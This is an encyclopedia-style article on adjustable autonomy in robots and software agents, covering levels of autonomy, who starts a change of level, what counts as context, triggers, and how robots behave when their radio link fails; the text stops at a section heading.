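# What "context" means in adjustable-autonomy decisions for robots and software agents

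## What is adjustable autonomy?

A robot or software agent has adjustable autonomy if it can change, while it works, how much it decides for itself and how much it leaves to a person. One example is a rescue robot that an operator steers by radio but that drives itself when the radio fails. Another is a program that plans a trip alone but asks for its user's consent before it pays. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 papers from 2010 to 2021, traces the interest in such systems to the 1970s. Roboticists hoped for machines that could cope with hostile and changing places, spare their operators some work, and combine the skills of people with those of computers.

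Autonomy has a more modest meaning in robotics than in philosophy. Beer, Fisk and Rogers define it as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan based on what it senses, and act towards a goal without external control, and Reinmund and colleagues adopt this definition. The goal may come from a person. A robot may also do one of these things alone and need help with another. In what Beer and her co-authors call batch processing, for example, the human and the robot both monitor the environment, the human sets the goals and makes the plan, and the robot carries it out. Autonomy differs from automation, in which a machine takes over a function that a person used to perform. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz give the example of a toaster, which is automated if it heats every kind of bread for the same time, but has a little autonomy if it senses how brown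 the bread is and stops accordingly.

### Levels of autonomy

A level of autonomy specifies how a system and a person divide deciding and acting. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines, presents an early and influential list of ten levels, with less need for human intervention at each higher level. The car industry's standard runs from Level 0, where the human drives, to Level 5, where the automation drives under any conditions.

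Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing control from trading it. A person and a computer share control when both are active at the same time, as when an operator guides an underwater arm while a computer limits the force of its grip. They trade control when they are active at different times, as when the operator presses a button, lets the computer unscrew a nut and then takes the arm back. Reinmund and colleagues do not count sharing as adjustable autonomy in itself, because it can go on indefinitely without any change of level. Trading does involve a change, but only between two extremes.

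Finer schemes put levels in between. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, use four, in a model of a robot that learns how far it can be left alone. They tested it partly on a simulated robot that delivers packages across a campus. A similar robot, invented for illustration, has come to a road that it must cross:

- Level 0, manual control: a person drives the robot across.
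- Level 1, action after approval: the robot proposes to cross and waits for an answer. If the person refuses, it stays where it is.
- Level 2, action under supervision: the robot starts across by itself while a person watches, ready to take over.
- Level 3, unsupervised action: the robot crosses and nobody watches.

Level 1 takes the robot's time and level 2 takes the person's attention, and sometimes only one of them is practical. Basich and colleagues also simulated a self-driving car that must pull into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The car can wait for approval before it pulls out, but waiting in the oncoming lane is dangerous, so they initially allow only manual control and supervision there.

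Software agents built on language models also have levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five by the user's role and illustrates each with the same agent and the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search queries and offers summaries. A collaborator edits a joint plan, keeps some of the tasks, such as the data analysis, and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and findings and can pause the work but cannot take it over. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a login screen, or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency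 off-switch.

These roles do not correspond exactly to the four robot levels. Approval belongs near the bottom of the robot scale, where the delivery robot needs it for every action, but near the top of the agent scale, where the agent needs it only occasionally. In the agent scheme, "operator" means the user who does most of the work; elsewhere in the field it means whoever supervises, helps or takes over from the system. The worked example shows that the level can vary while the model, its tools and its surroundings stay the same. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They mean the developer's decision, however, and their scheme defines levels without giving a rule for moving between them during a task.

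### Why a fixed level fails

Designers who set a system's level of autonomy in advance have to guess what situations it will face. According to Reinmund and colleagues, setting the level in advance makes it hard for operators to step in when the automation fails and leaves the human-robot team unable to adapt when its surroundings change.

Suppose the delivery robot's designers fix it at level 1 for every road. This wastes the operator's time on empty roads but is sensible on busy ones, where a person may judge the gaps in the traffic better than the robot does. If the radio link drops, no approval can arrive, and the robot stands at the kerb until somebody fetches it. If its position sensor begins to fail, the robot may report that it is at the crossing when it is several metres short. An operator who relies on that report will approve the wrong manoeuvre, and would do better to drive the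 robot using its camera.

Keeping the robot at level 3 solves the radio problem but worsens the problems caused by the busy road and the bad sensor. These problems can also occur together. If the link drops while the sensor is failing, the robot loses its helper when it most needs one. None of the four levels works well then, and it may be best for the robot to stop somewhere safe.

In 1999, the AAAI, an American learned society for artificial intelligence, held a symposium that brought together early researchers on adjustable autonomy. The symposium's co-chairs defined the term as "dynamically adjusting the level of autonomy of an agent depending on the situation". The definition does not specify which facts make up "the situation", which most researchers now call the context.

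### Who may start a change

Initiative is the authority to start a change in the level of autonomy. Under operator initiative, only the person has this authority. As an example, Reinmund and colleagues cite an interface by Lin and Goodrich that lets an operator set how long a simulated drone may fly by itself. They also classify a design by Bush and co-workers as operator initiative, even though the robot predicts how likely it is to reach its goal and requests a change of level, because the operator can refuse.

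Under system initiative, software called the control switcher makes the change. One such switcher, by Doroodgar and co-workers, learns to assign each task to the human or the robot, depending on which it predicts will do it more efficiently. System initiative still requires a person, because a switch to manual control works only if somebody is available, alert and willing to take over after a period of inactivity. Research on self-driving cars has raised concerns about how attentive people are after such periods.

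In a mixed-initiative system, both the human and the agent can change the level of autonomy. Each needs some understanding of the other's state, knowledge and capabilities, or one may raise the level while the other lowers it.

Initiative in changing the level of autonomy is easy to confuse with the level. A delivery robot that requests approval to cross a road is working normally at level 1. If it proposed to cross all such roads without approval in future, it would be proposing a change of level.

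Thirty of the 42 papers in the review define their subject, and they use six terms for it: adjustable, adaptive, variable, sliding, adaptable and dynamic autonomy. Some authors use "adjustable" only when the operator starts the change and "adaptive" only when the system does. But Basich and colleagues call a system adjustable when it alters its own level, and the co-chairs of the 1999 symposium allowed for either the operator or the system to start the change. "Adjustable autonomy" is more useful in its broad sense, which covers any arrangement in which the level can change during operation, whoever starts the change. A trigger is a particular observed change, such as the loss of the radio link, that sets off a change of level. Context is all the facts about the present situation that bear on which level is best. Capability is what a system can do successfully in a given situation at a given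 level, and permission is what people let it do, whether or not it is capable of doing it.

### The objection to a single scale

Several critics reject the idea, which a scale from manual control to full autonomy seems to imply, that the person loses whatever the machine gains. Bradshaw and co-workers argue that a more autonomous system does not need correspondingly less human control, and that introducing one tends to create new and mentally demanding work for operators. Shneiderman replaces the scale with two dimensions, human control and machine autonomy, so a design can be high on both. Endsley argues that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseer is to notice critical information and take over when necessary.

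Goodrich and colleagues add that Sheridan's levels take the machine's capability for granted. The levels specify a relationship, namely who is responsible for starting, stopping or interrupting the machine's behaviour. Their own measure, which they call fulfilment, is a property of the machine:

$$\text{fulfilment} = \frac{\text{courses of behaviour that reach the goal in time}}{\text{all courses of behaviour open to the machine}}$$

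A thermostat whose only goal is to keep a room at or below a set temperature, and which has a strong enough air conditioner, scores a perfect 1 because it never needs help. Yet it can do almost nothing, so a single number for autonomy does not distinguish how little help a system needs from how many things it can do.

The usual reply is to keep the levels but set them separately for each function. Parasuraman and co-workers divide a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own degree of automation. The delivery robot could watch the traffic unsupervised and still need approval to cross. Reinmund and colleagues recommend that designers be this specific, arguing that working systems already allocate autonomy by function. Basich and colleagues instead attach the permitted levels to each combination of situation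 and action, so one robot can be unsupervised on the footpath and need approval at the road on the same trip.

This addresses the complaint about the trade-off fairly well, since a person can keep full control of one decision while the machine handles the surrounding tasks. It does much less to address Endsley's point, because an operator who has left the robot to watch traffic may struggle to judge whether it should cross, however carefully the designers have divided the functions. The comparative evidence is also thin, as no study in the 2024 review tested a system with intermediate levels against one that switches between manual and autonomous control.

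### Choice as a Markov decision process

Some control switchers rest on a Markov decision process, a model of choice over time. It has four ingredients. The states are the situations that can arise, such as "at the kerb, heavy traffic, radio working". The actions are what the robot can do in them: wait, cross, take the long way round. For each state and action there is a set of probabilities for the state that comes next, and there is a cost, in minutes or risk or the operator's time (some versions use rewards instead). The process is called Markov because those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, and not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and to solve the process is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost up to the goal. In symbols, the lowest expected cost $V^*(s)$ from a state $s$ satisfies

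$$V^*(s) = \min_a \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$ and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$. At the goal the cost is zero.

An example from Goodrich and colleagues shows how much the best policy depends on conditions. A simulated robot must cross a 17-by-17 grid from one corner to the opposite corner, past some walls. It receives a reward of 2 at the goal and a penalty of 1 whenever it moves towards a wall. In the hard version, the robot moves as intended only 40% of the time. Each step of delay also cuts the value of a reward by a tenth, so at the start the goal, at least 32 steps away, is worth at most about 3% of its full value. The best policy near the start is to hover around one cell, because the narrow passages ahead make a collision likely and the goal is worth too little to justify the risk.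 In the easy version, the robot moves as intended 90% of the time, distant rewards keep nearly all their value, the time limit is longer, and a high proportion of runs succeed. Because all three settings change together, the improvement is not due to more reliable movement alone.

This grid does not include a person. Basich and colleagues add one by making the level of autonomy part of both the state and the action. The policy then prescribes a level along with each move. In heavy traffic, for example, it might prescribe "cross, after approval".

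## What do researchers count as context?

A policy can respond only to the facts that its states contain. If the delivery robot's designers leave traffic out of the states, the policy will set the same level of autonomy for a busy road as for an empty one. The designers therefore have to choose which facts go into the model. Researchers call such facts the context, but they disagree about what the word covers.

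### A definition from computing

The best-known definition comes from work on "context-aware" software, such as a handheld museum guide that changes what it shows as the visitor walks around. Schilit and Theimer introduced the term in 1994 and explained context by listing examples, namely location, the people and objects nearby, and changes to those objects. Other researchers offered synonyms, such as "environment" or "situation". Dey (2001), in *Understanding and Using Context*, found both approaches hard to apply, because a list doesn't help readers decide whether something not on it is context, and a synonym needs defining as much as the original word.

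Dey instead defined context as "any information that can be used to characterise the situation of an entity". His entities are the people, places and objects that matter when somebody uses an application, including the user and the application. A later wording, in *Context Awareness and Mobile Devices*, adds the environment around them. *Context Aware Computing for The Internet of Things*, a survey of 50 projects by Perera, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2013), treats a 1999 version by Abowd and co-workers as the one the research community widely accepts.

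This definition excludes almost nothing because it requires the entity to be relevant, but not the information about it. The road is relevant to the delivery robot's crossing, so the volume of traffic is context, but so are the street's name and the year the council laid the kerb. Zimmermann, Lorenz and Oppermann (2007) complained in *An Operational Definition of Context* that the available definitions were still either too general or incomplete.

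Dey's own example applies a narrower test than his definition. He asks whether two facts are context for an indoor tour guide. He counts the presence of other people because it characterises the user's situation, since a group may want to see different sites from a lone visitor. He excludes the weather because it does not affect an application that people use indoors. But the weather can characterise a user's situation without affecting the application. A visitor soaked from the rain is in a different situation from a dry one, so by the letter of the definition the rain would count. Dey does require relevance, but in his definition of a context-aware *system*, which uses context to provide information or services relevant to the user's task.

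A broad definition of context can cause problems in a Markov decision process, because every additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Ten such facts give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million, and the designers need probabilities and rewards for all of them. Perera and colleagues describe a similar problem with sensors. Early context-aware systems had so few sensors that designers could collect and analyse data from all of them, which is not feasible with billions of connected devices.

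Hirst (1997), in *Context as a Spurious Concept*, had already argued that context can't be defined by its properties. He compares it to a stressor, which is anything that causes stress. A traffic jam is a stressor for a driver who minds it but not for one who is glad of the delay, so a stressor can be identified only by its effect. Hirst argues that almost anything can be context in the same way, and that only its effect shows whether it is. He was criticizing a formal logic by McCarthy and Buvač, which treats contexts as objects of a single type and leaves the word undefined, and he was mainly interested in natural language.

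Hirst concludes that there can be no general theory of context, only theories of context for particular purposes. This is much less of an obstacle for adjustable autonomy, because the purpose is known. Researchers can look for factors that change which level of autonomy is best.

### Four kinds of trigger

Reinmund and colleagues studied the question by reviewing robotics papers. They found 294 papers by searching four databases, then added 438 by following citations to and from influential earlier work. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they had 154. They narrowed these to 67 by giving priority to heavily cited papers and well-regarded journals and conferences, then to 42 by reading the papers in full.

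These papers shared no definition of variable autonomy, the reviewers' term for adjustable autonomy, so the reviewers extracted each paper's own and grouped the recurring ideas. These ideas were that the robot has several levels of autonomy and can move between them during operation, that it works with a person whose abilities differ from its own, and that the changes in level are deliberate and triggered by cues from the context. The reviewers combined them into a definition of variable autonomy as a strategy for human-robot interaction in which the robot's level of autonomy changes during operation "in response to changes in context". The definition applies only to robots because the reviewers excluded software without a physical body.

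The reviewers do not define context separately. The nearest they come is a classification of triggers, which draws on earlier work on adaptive systems and has four categories:

- **Task.** De Visser and Parasuraman designed a system that moves from manual to autonomous control as the number of vehicles under one operator's supervision rises.
- **Operator.** Zhao and co-workers used eye trackers and sensor wristbands to estimate how hard the operator was thinking and how stressed they were.
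- **System.** Some robots compare their current performance with the performance they should be achieving, and change level when it falls below a threshold.
- **Environment.** A robot may go into manual control when it enters a place that is new to it.

This is more useful to a designer than Dey's definition, because it suggests where to look, but the categories overlap. Radio signal strength depends largely on buildings and distance, which are outside the robot, yet Ramesh and co-workers include its rate of change in a measure of the robot's own health, and Reinmund and colleagues class that measure as a system trigger. If the delivery robot drives into mud, a camera might detect the mud, the wheels might slip, and the delivery might fall behind schedule. The mud would then have caused an environment trigger, a system trigger and a task trigger. The categories classify the signals that a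 control switcher receives rather than their causes, so a designer who counts each signal as a separate problem will overestimate how much has gone wrong.

The operator category has a different difficulty because it includes the operator's decisions as well as their condition. An operator's choice to take over therefore counts as a trigger for changing the level of autonomy, but it does not explain why the new level is better. The explanation has to come from something the operator noticed, such as a child running towards the road.

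Authors in the review also differ on what they include in context. Valero-Gomez and co-workers describe adaptive autonomy as adjusting the level of autonomy according to "the task and context", which treats the task as separate from context.

### A narrower account

One can also restrict context to the robot and its surroundings. It then consists of the environmental conditions, the system's state, and the system's capability in those conditions. For the delivery robot, the conditions would be the traffic and the radio link, the state would be the battery charge and the error in its position, and the capability would be its chances of getting across safely at each level of autonomy.

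The first two parts correspond roughly to the environment and system triggers in the review. The review has no separate category for capability, but covers it indirectly by counting the predicted likelihood of failure as a task trigger. Capability is also a reason for changing who does what. Mostafa, Ahmad and colleagues (2017), in *Formulating layered adjustable autonomy for unmanned aerial vehicles*, tested a drone system that assesses its agents' autonomy when they select a task, when they select actions and when they carry them out. They report that the system uses its agents' abilities well when a more competent agent takes over from a less competent one.

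Capability is an odd item on the list because it connects facts that sensors can measure, such as traffic and battery charge, to the likely result of acting on them. The same robot, with the same software, may be able to cross an empty road unsupervised but not a busy one. If a designer already knows the traffic and the robot's state, capability adds information about how well the robot does in similar scenes, not about the present scene itself. Getting that information usually takes a record of earlier attempts.

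Capability also needs to be kept separate from permission. In a 2004 review, Bradshaw and co-workers distinguished four things that an adjustment can change: what a robot can do, what it is allowed to do, what it is required to do, and what others think it could plausibly do. When a control switcher moves the delivery robot from level 3 to level 1, it withdraws a permission. The switch doesn't change the robot's ability to cross, though an earlier fall in that ability may be the reason for the switch.

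The narrow account is easier to implement, since it mostly covers things the machine can measure about itself and its surroundings. But two identical robots at identical kerbs can need different levels of autonomy. If one robot's operator is watching the screen and the other's is dealing with an emergency elsewhere, a request for approval makes sense only for the first robot. If one robot carries urgent medicine and the other carries leaflets, a long wait does much more harm when it delays the medicine. The narrow account misses both differences because neither is a fact about the environment in the usual sense, the robot's state or its capability.

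### Context as a way of rating robots

The ALFUS framework (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which Huang and co-workers developed with military robots in mind, also depends on context, but uses it to rate a robot's level of autonomy. As Reinmund and colleagues summarise it, the framework scores the robot on three axes, each with its own set of measurements: the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment, and how far it depends on people. Together, these measurements determine the rating, so a robot that manages a complex mission in difficult terrain with little human help gets a high one.

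A vehicle that finds its own way through a ruined building therefore rates higher than a vacuum cleaner that works alone in an empty room, although both are unsupervised.

A control switcher also takes account of complexity and difficulty, but it solves a different problem:

$$\text{rating} = f(\text{mission complexity},\ \text{environmental difficulty},\ \text{human independence})$$

$$\text{level to use now} = g(\text{context now})$$

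In the first formula, the amount of human involvement is one of the inputs. An assessor observes how much help the robot had and works out a rating. In the second, that amount is the output, because the switcher has to decide how much help the robot should have.

The same fact can therefore affect the two in opposite ways. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a road covered in snow. If it crosses without help, the snow raises its ALFUS rating, because the crossing was harder. For the switcher, the snow may be a good reason to lower the autonomy level and fetch a person. Using an ALFUS score as a switching rule would be a mistake, because the score measures how much independence the robot has managed in given conditions, not whether independence is wise on this occasion. The score could still be useful evidence, since there is more reason to let a robot with a high rating in snow cross by itself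 than one that has only worked on dry pavements.

### What a designer must specify

Mostafa, Ahmad and Mustapha (2019), in *Adjustable autonomy*, reviewed 171 papers, 78 of them in detail, with a focus on systems of several agents. One of their aims was to state what anybody who designs an adjustable-autonomy system has to specify. Reinmund and colleagues list six requirements from that review, which the delivery robot can illustrate:

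1. A definition of autonomy, such as the right to start crossing a road without asking.
2. Measures of autonomy, such as the share of crossings that the robot makes without help.
3. The available modes, which here are levels 0 to 3.
4. The agent that controls changes of mode: the robot, the operator or both.
5. The pattern of interaction between the human and the agent, including how the robot asks and how long it waits for an answer.
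6. A technique for evaluating the adjustments, for example by checking whether switching to level 1 reduced the number of near misses.

Context is not a separate item on the list. A designer could address all six points without saying what should make the robot switch from one level to another. The sixth comes closest, because judging whether an adjustment was good requires knowing the circumstances in which the system made it, but that judgement comes after the adjustment.

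Reinmund and colleagues argue that three of the requirements (defining autonomy, measuring it and arranging the interaction) apply to autonomous systems in general. They propose replacing these with four questions about changes in autonomy: who starts them, what aspects they alter, when somebody decides on them, and why they occur. The last question, about triggers, gives context an explicit place in the design. The older list is still useful as a checklist, because a switcher that reads its context very well will do little good if nobody has decided how long it should wait for an answer.

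### Situation, state and trigger

Several words are easily confused with "context". In ordinary use, "state" is the narrowest of them and means how one thing is now, such as a robot's battery charge or the traffic on a road. Dey describes a "situation" as a collection of the states of relevant entities, and he proposed building the idea into software. His Context Toolkit was a set of components for gathering context, some of which could combine simple readings into a larger conclusion, such as using the sensors in a conference room to infer that a meeting was taking place. Programmers had to consult these components one by one and work out for themselves when the right states had all occurred together. With a "situation", they could describe the combination once and leave the toolkit to detect it. Dey admitted that he had not yet found a way to allow very complex situations while keeping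 the descriptions simple.

For the delivery robot, "at the kerb, heavy traffic, radio link down" would be a situation in this sense. The whole situation also includes the street's name and the kerb's age, but these are not part of the context because they don't affect the autonomy level.

The word "state" has another meaning in a Markov decision process, where it covers everything the model distinguishes, including the robot, the road and perhaps the operator, so it is closer to a situation than to a system state. Designers may leave out facts that matter because they forgot them or could not measure them. If ice makes crossing dangerous and the model has no entry for ice, then ice is part of the context but not the state, and the policy will be the same whether or not there is ice.

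Triggers don't always match changes in context. If the road freezes and the robot can't detect ice, the context has changed without a trigger. A loose cable can also produce a trigger by making a working radio appear dead, although the link is sound. A radio signal may weaken steadily for several minutes, but a switcher with a fixed threshold reacts only at the moment the signal drops below it. That threshold is a design choice, and two sensible designers could set it differently while agreeing about what counts as context.

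### Before operation and during it

Designers can also take account of context before the robot starts work. Reinmund and colleagues distinguish systems in which people define changes in autonomy level in advance from systems that decide on them during operation, a distinction they found missing from earlier reviews. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* makes a related distinction for robots generally, between human involvement before and during operation.

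Small and co-workers describe a form of advance planning called Assigned Responsibility. People divide a task into segments and assign a level of autonomy to each. The robot monitors its progress and changes level as it passes from one segment to the next. A delivery could consist of a footpath at level 3, a main road at level 1 and a second footpath at level 3. To write this plan, the designers have to know about the traffic on the main road, the width of the paths and the local rules. This information is design-time context because the designers consider it once and build the result into the plan. During the trip, the robot only needs to recognise which segment it has reached.

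Small and co-workers suggest that this spares the operator mental effort and lets designers state exactly when the robot will use automation, which helps them comply with legal and ethical requirements. But the plan is rigid, so if a burst pipe sends all the traffic down a side street classed as quiet, the robot will still cross that street at level 3.

Alternatively, the operator or the control switcher reads the context at run time and chooses an autonomy level. The robot could then detect the diverted traffic and ask for approval. But its behavior is harder to predict, and the operator may get control back without being ready for it. Some designs combine the two arrangements. Romay and co-workers, for example, let designers set a level for each segment and let the operator change it at run time.

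The division between following a plan and switching at run time is not sharp. A robot that follows a plan still has to read at least its own progress at run time. The designers of a run-time switcher still decide beforehand which sensors to fit, which facts to represent and often which thresholds to use. They have to predict that traffic will matter, for example, though not how heavy it will be on a particular afternoon.

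### A test of relevance

The following test is this reference's own. A fact is context for a decision about autonomy if changing that fact could change which level is best. In symbols, let $x$ be the present value of the fact, $x'$ another value that it might take, and $r$ everything else about the situation. Let $L^*$ be the best level. The fact is context if, for some possible $x'$,

$$L^*(x, r) \neq L^*(x', r)$$

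The test keeps Hirst's idea that context can be recognized by its effects, and specifies that the effect must be on the decision. This adds a requirement missing from Dey's definition, under which information only has to describe the situation.

Suppose the delivery robot is waiting at a busy road with its radio working, and level 1, action after approval, is best. If the radio link fails, the robot can't get approval, so another choice must be best, such as crossing unsupervised at a safer place or stopping until somebody comes. The state of the link therefore passes the test, but the street's name doesn't, because renaming the street wouldn't change which level is best.

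A small drop from a full battery does not pass either, because the robot has ample charge for any of the four levels at both 100% and 97%. A drop of the same size can matter when the battery is low. Suppose the robot needs 12% to get home and waiting for approval uses 3%. If its charge falls from 17% to 14%, it no longer has enough to wait and still get home. Level 2, in which the robot starts across while a person watches, may now be better. Battery charge is therefore worth monitoring, although most changes in it are not worth acting on.

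Facts can also matter jointly. If a robot has two independent radio links, losing one changes nothing while the other works, so a designer who tests the loss of each link with everything else working would wrongly dismiss both. At design time, the designer should therefore ask whether a fact could matter under *any* plausible values of the other facts, $r$. At run time, the switcher can hold $r$ at its present value and check whether this change matters now.

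The answer depends on what "best" means. Schoolchildren near a crossing may not affect the level of autonomy a delivery company prefers if it considers only delivery time, but they may matter more than anything else on the street if it also considers the risk of injury. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about what belongs to the context because they value outcomes differently.

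Designers also don't usually know the best level of autonomy for every situation in advance. They have to estimate it from trials, simulations or the robot's own experience, so the list of relevant facts is provisional. A relevant fact may still be impossible to measure, or not worth measuring. Reinmund and colleagues point out that sensors that monitor an operator or a robot's surroundings can create privacy and security problems, and that cameras and microphones in a home may record personal information. For example, where a resident is may well affect how much a care robot should do by itself, but the designers may still decide not to put a camera in the bedroom.

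## How does the environment affect the level of autonomy?

Designers who let the environment change a robot's level of autonomy commonly consider five conditions: the terrain, obstacles, the weather, whether the place is new to the robot, and the radio link to the operator. None of these always requires less autonomy. Reinmund and colleagues note that weather and obstacles may require an operator either to take control from the robot or to hand control to it. Thick fog, for example, handicaps an operator who sees only through the robot's camera, but it may hardly affect a robot that navigates by radar. The right level of autonomy depends on how much a condition hampers the robot compared with the person who could take over.

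### From a sensor reading to a judgement

Software can detect some environmental conditions with almost no interpretation. For example, the robot in *Real-Time Remote Control via VR over Limited Wireless Connectivity* (2024) checks its link by sending a short test message to its server every 0.1 seconds. No sensor measures whether an area is hazardous, so software has to infer that from several readings.

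Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, describe software that does this for disaster sites. It turns four kinds of reading into scores between 0 and 1, which they call semantic indicators because they concern the meaning of a scene. One score covers noise in the robot's lidar, the laser scanner it uses to find its way. The software measures the noise as a variance, $\sigma^2$, and puts it through an S-shaped curve:

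$$S_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(\sigma^2 - 1)}}$$

A variance of 0.5 gives a score of 0.08, and a variance of 1 gives 0.5. At about 1.4, where noise stopped the robot's navigation in preliminary tests, the score is 0.88. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so small fluctuations in variance noticeably change the score only near the point where the robot begins to have difficulty.

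A similar curve converts the radiation dose rate into a score. For other hazards, the software looks for warning signs on dangerous materials and ranks them by the danger to a robot, so explosives rank high, corrosives medium and poison low. Each sign adds its danger rating divided by the square of its distance. The fourth score estimates whether people are nearby, perhaps under rubble, from the belongings in view. Phones, keys and watches count more than backpacks because people tend to have them on their bodies, and objects close together count more than scattered ones.

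The software then combines the four scores into a measure of how much is going on in the scene, called situational semantic richness:

$$R = \sum_i e^{S_i/0.99}\, S_i$$

The exponential gives extra weight to high scores, so one alarming reading raises the total more than several moderate ones. Four scores of 0.3 produce a total of 1.62, while one score of 0.9 and three of 0.1 produce 2.57, although both sets add up to 1.2. Another curve then converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. To limit the effect of a false detection, the software averages the five latest results, with most weight on the newest.

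A high total is meant to alert the operator that a scene needs attention. Ruan and colleagues leave the step from total to level of autonomy to a later paper. That step is not trivial, because different causes can produce the same total. Explosives and a buried person can both raise it, but the explosives may be a reason to pull the robot back, while the person may be a reason to drive it closer by hand.

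The researchers chose the constants by hand because they knew of no dataset that covered all four kinds of reading. Hand-picked constants make the scores easy to explain and adjust, but also easy to get wrong. With the published constants, a dose rate of 2 microsieverts an hour scores over 0.99. Ruan and colleagues describe a score of 1 as radiation that can instantly damage the robot, but 2 microsieverts an hour is only about five times the upper end of normal background radiation and far too weak to harm electronics. A control switcher that relied on this score would call the operator to a harmless source.

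### Do such scores help an operator?

In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested three of the scores: laser noise, radiation and signs of human activity. They analysed results from 14 of the 16 university staff and students they recruited. They excluded one participant who never used the autonomous mode because, she said, she had "zero trust in any robot system", and another who did not follow the instructions.

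Each participant ran a robot through an outdoor mock disaster site twice, once with the scores on the screen and once without. The researchers varied the order and used two layouts to limit the effects of practice. Participants had five minutes to get the robot to the end of its route and find as many victims as they could, one of whom was hidden off the route. Throughout the run, they also had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images. The robot could follow the route on its own, but participants could take manual control at any time. The researchers advised them to do so when the situation changed, for instance when personal belongings appeared.

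| Measure | With the scores | p | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to change level when the situation changed | Shorter | 0.040 | 0.57 |
| Workload, from a standard questionnaire | Lower | 0.007 | 0.72 |
| Trust in their own picture of the situation | Higher | 0.031 | 0.58 |
| Trust in the robotic system | No significant difference | 0.080 | 0.47 |
| Victims found | No significant difference | 0.102 | 0.44 |

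Seven other measures, including how often the autonomy level changed and whether operators reached the end of the route, did not differ significantly either. So operators reacted faster and felt less burdened, but the study did not show that they performed the task better.

Even the positive results are tentative. The researchers tested twelve measures without correcting for the number of tests because, they say, the study was exploratory. A strict correction would require p to be below about 0.004, and none of the results meets that threshold. The system also sounded a warning whenever a score rose, so the alarm may partly explain the faster reactions. However, some participants waited for the three-second sound to finish before they switched, which would have slowed them down.

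Among participants who had little trust in the robot, those without the scores mostly left it in autonomous mode, while those with the scores mostly drove it themselves. Ruan and colleagues suggest that people who distrust a robot still won't take over unless they think they understand its surroundings. If that is right, better information about the environment can make manual control a more realistic option even when the environment is the same. The study had only 14 participants, so this evidence is only suggestive.

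### When the radio link fails

Losing the radio link makes the environment harder for the human-robot team, but the robot can then only act alone or stop. Designers have given robots different amounts of freedom when this happens.

The logistics robots in *Coordinating Large-Scale Robot Networks with Motion and Communication Uncertainties for Logistics Applications* (2019) have very little autonomy. A robot that loses contact continues along its planned path until it has taken a fixed number of steps, K, or reached the exit of its sector, and then stops. Meanwhile, the sector's controller works out how far the robot could have gone, closes that area to other robots and halts any already inside. Increasing K delays the traffic blockage but closes more of the floor.

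Other robots may finish what they are doing. The robot in *Real-Time Remote Control via VR* drives itself to the last target its operator gave it. In *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025), a robot arm sets down a second robot, the Stinger, and sends it a message to begin positioning its legs. In one recorded run, the wireless network went down after this message. The Stinger completed the movement, waited for the network to return and then reported that it had finished, which triggered the next step. The Stinger could safely act alone within its task, but it could not start the next stage of the joint work without telling its partner.

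Exploration robots need more autonomy because they often have to leave radio range to do their job. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes walking robots built for an underground exploration contest. Their supervisor can set a time limit for exploring out of range, after which the robot heads home. The robots in *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) likewise stop exploring after a period without contact and move towards an area with a strong signal. They can also change their radio environment by dropping relays as they go.

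In the CERBERUS design, the person still decides how much autonomy the robot has during the blackout, but decides before it starts. The time budget limits how long the robot may act on its own, and how long it should be depends on the robot's abilities. *ACHORD* (2022), which reports on a team of robots with intermittent radio contact, concludes that long outages are acceptable if the robots can reliably judge when to come back and transfer their data. Where the radio covers a large area, a supervisor has more chances to intervene and simpler autonomy is enough.

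### An unfamiliar place with no link

Novelty usually pushes the other way. A robot in a place unlike those its designers tested may misjudge what it sees, and a person can often make better sense of it. For the delivery robot, the two conditions combine as follows:

| | Radio working | Radio down |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar place** | Level 3 on quiet paths, level 1 at busy roads | Level 3 on quiet paths, for a limited time |
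| **Unfamiliar place** | Level 0 or level 1 | No level works well |

Suppose roadworks force the robot off its usual street and into an unmapped park where trees block the signal. A designer may have written two sensible rules: "if the link fails, go to level 3" and "if the place is new, go to level 0". Both now apply. If the switcher follows the link rule, the robot drives unsupervised through the place where it is least reliable. If it follows the novelty rule, the robot waits for commands that cannot arrive. Giving one rule priority doesn't solve the problem, because the link rule depends on the robot being in a familiar place and the novelty rule depends on a working link.

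Often the robot's best response is to go back the way it came. It has just driven that path, so the path is the only part of the park that is not new to it, and it leads back to the last place where the radio worked. The CERBERUS robots similarly retrace their path if they fail to move for a set time. If a gate has closed or the battery is too low to retrace the path, the robot should stop.

Whether a robot can stop safely depends on where it is. A delivery robot that stops on a cycle path is an obstacle, and the logistics robots can stop where they are only because a controller keeps the others away. The delivery robot therefore needs to remember the last spot where it could stand without blocking anyone, and go there when it loses the link, while it still can. A stopped robot may also be hard to find. *ACHORD* describes a robot that got stuck out of radio range. A second robot came close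 enough to collect and relay its data, which the team would otherwise have lost.

### Conditions written down in advance

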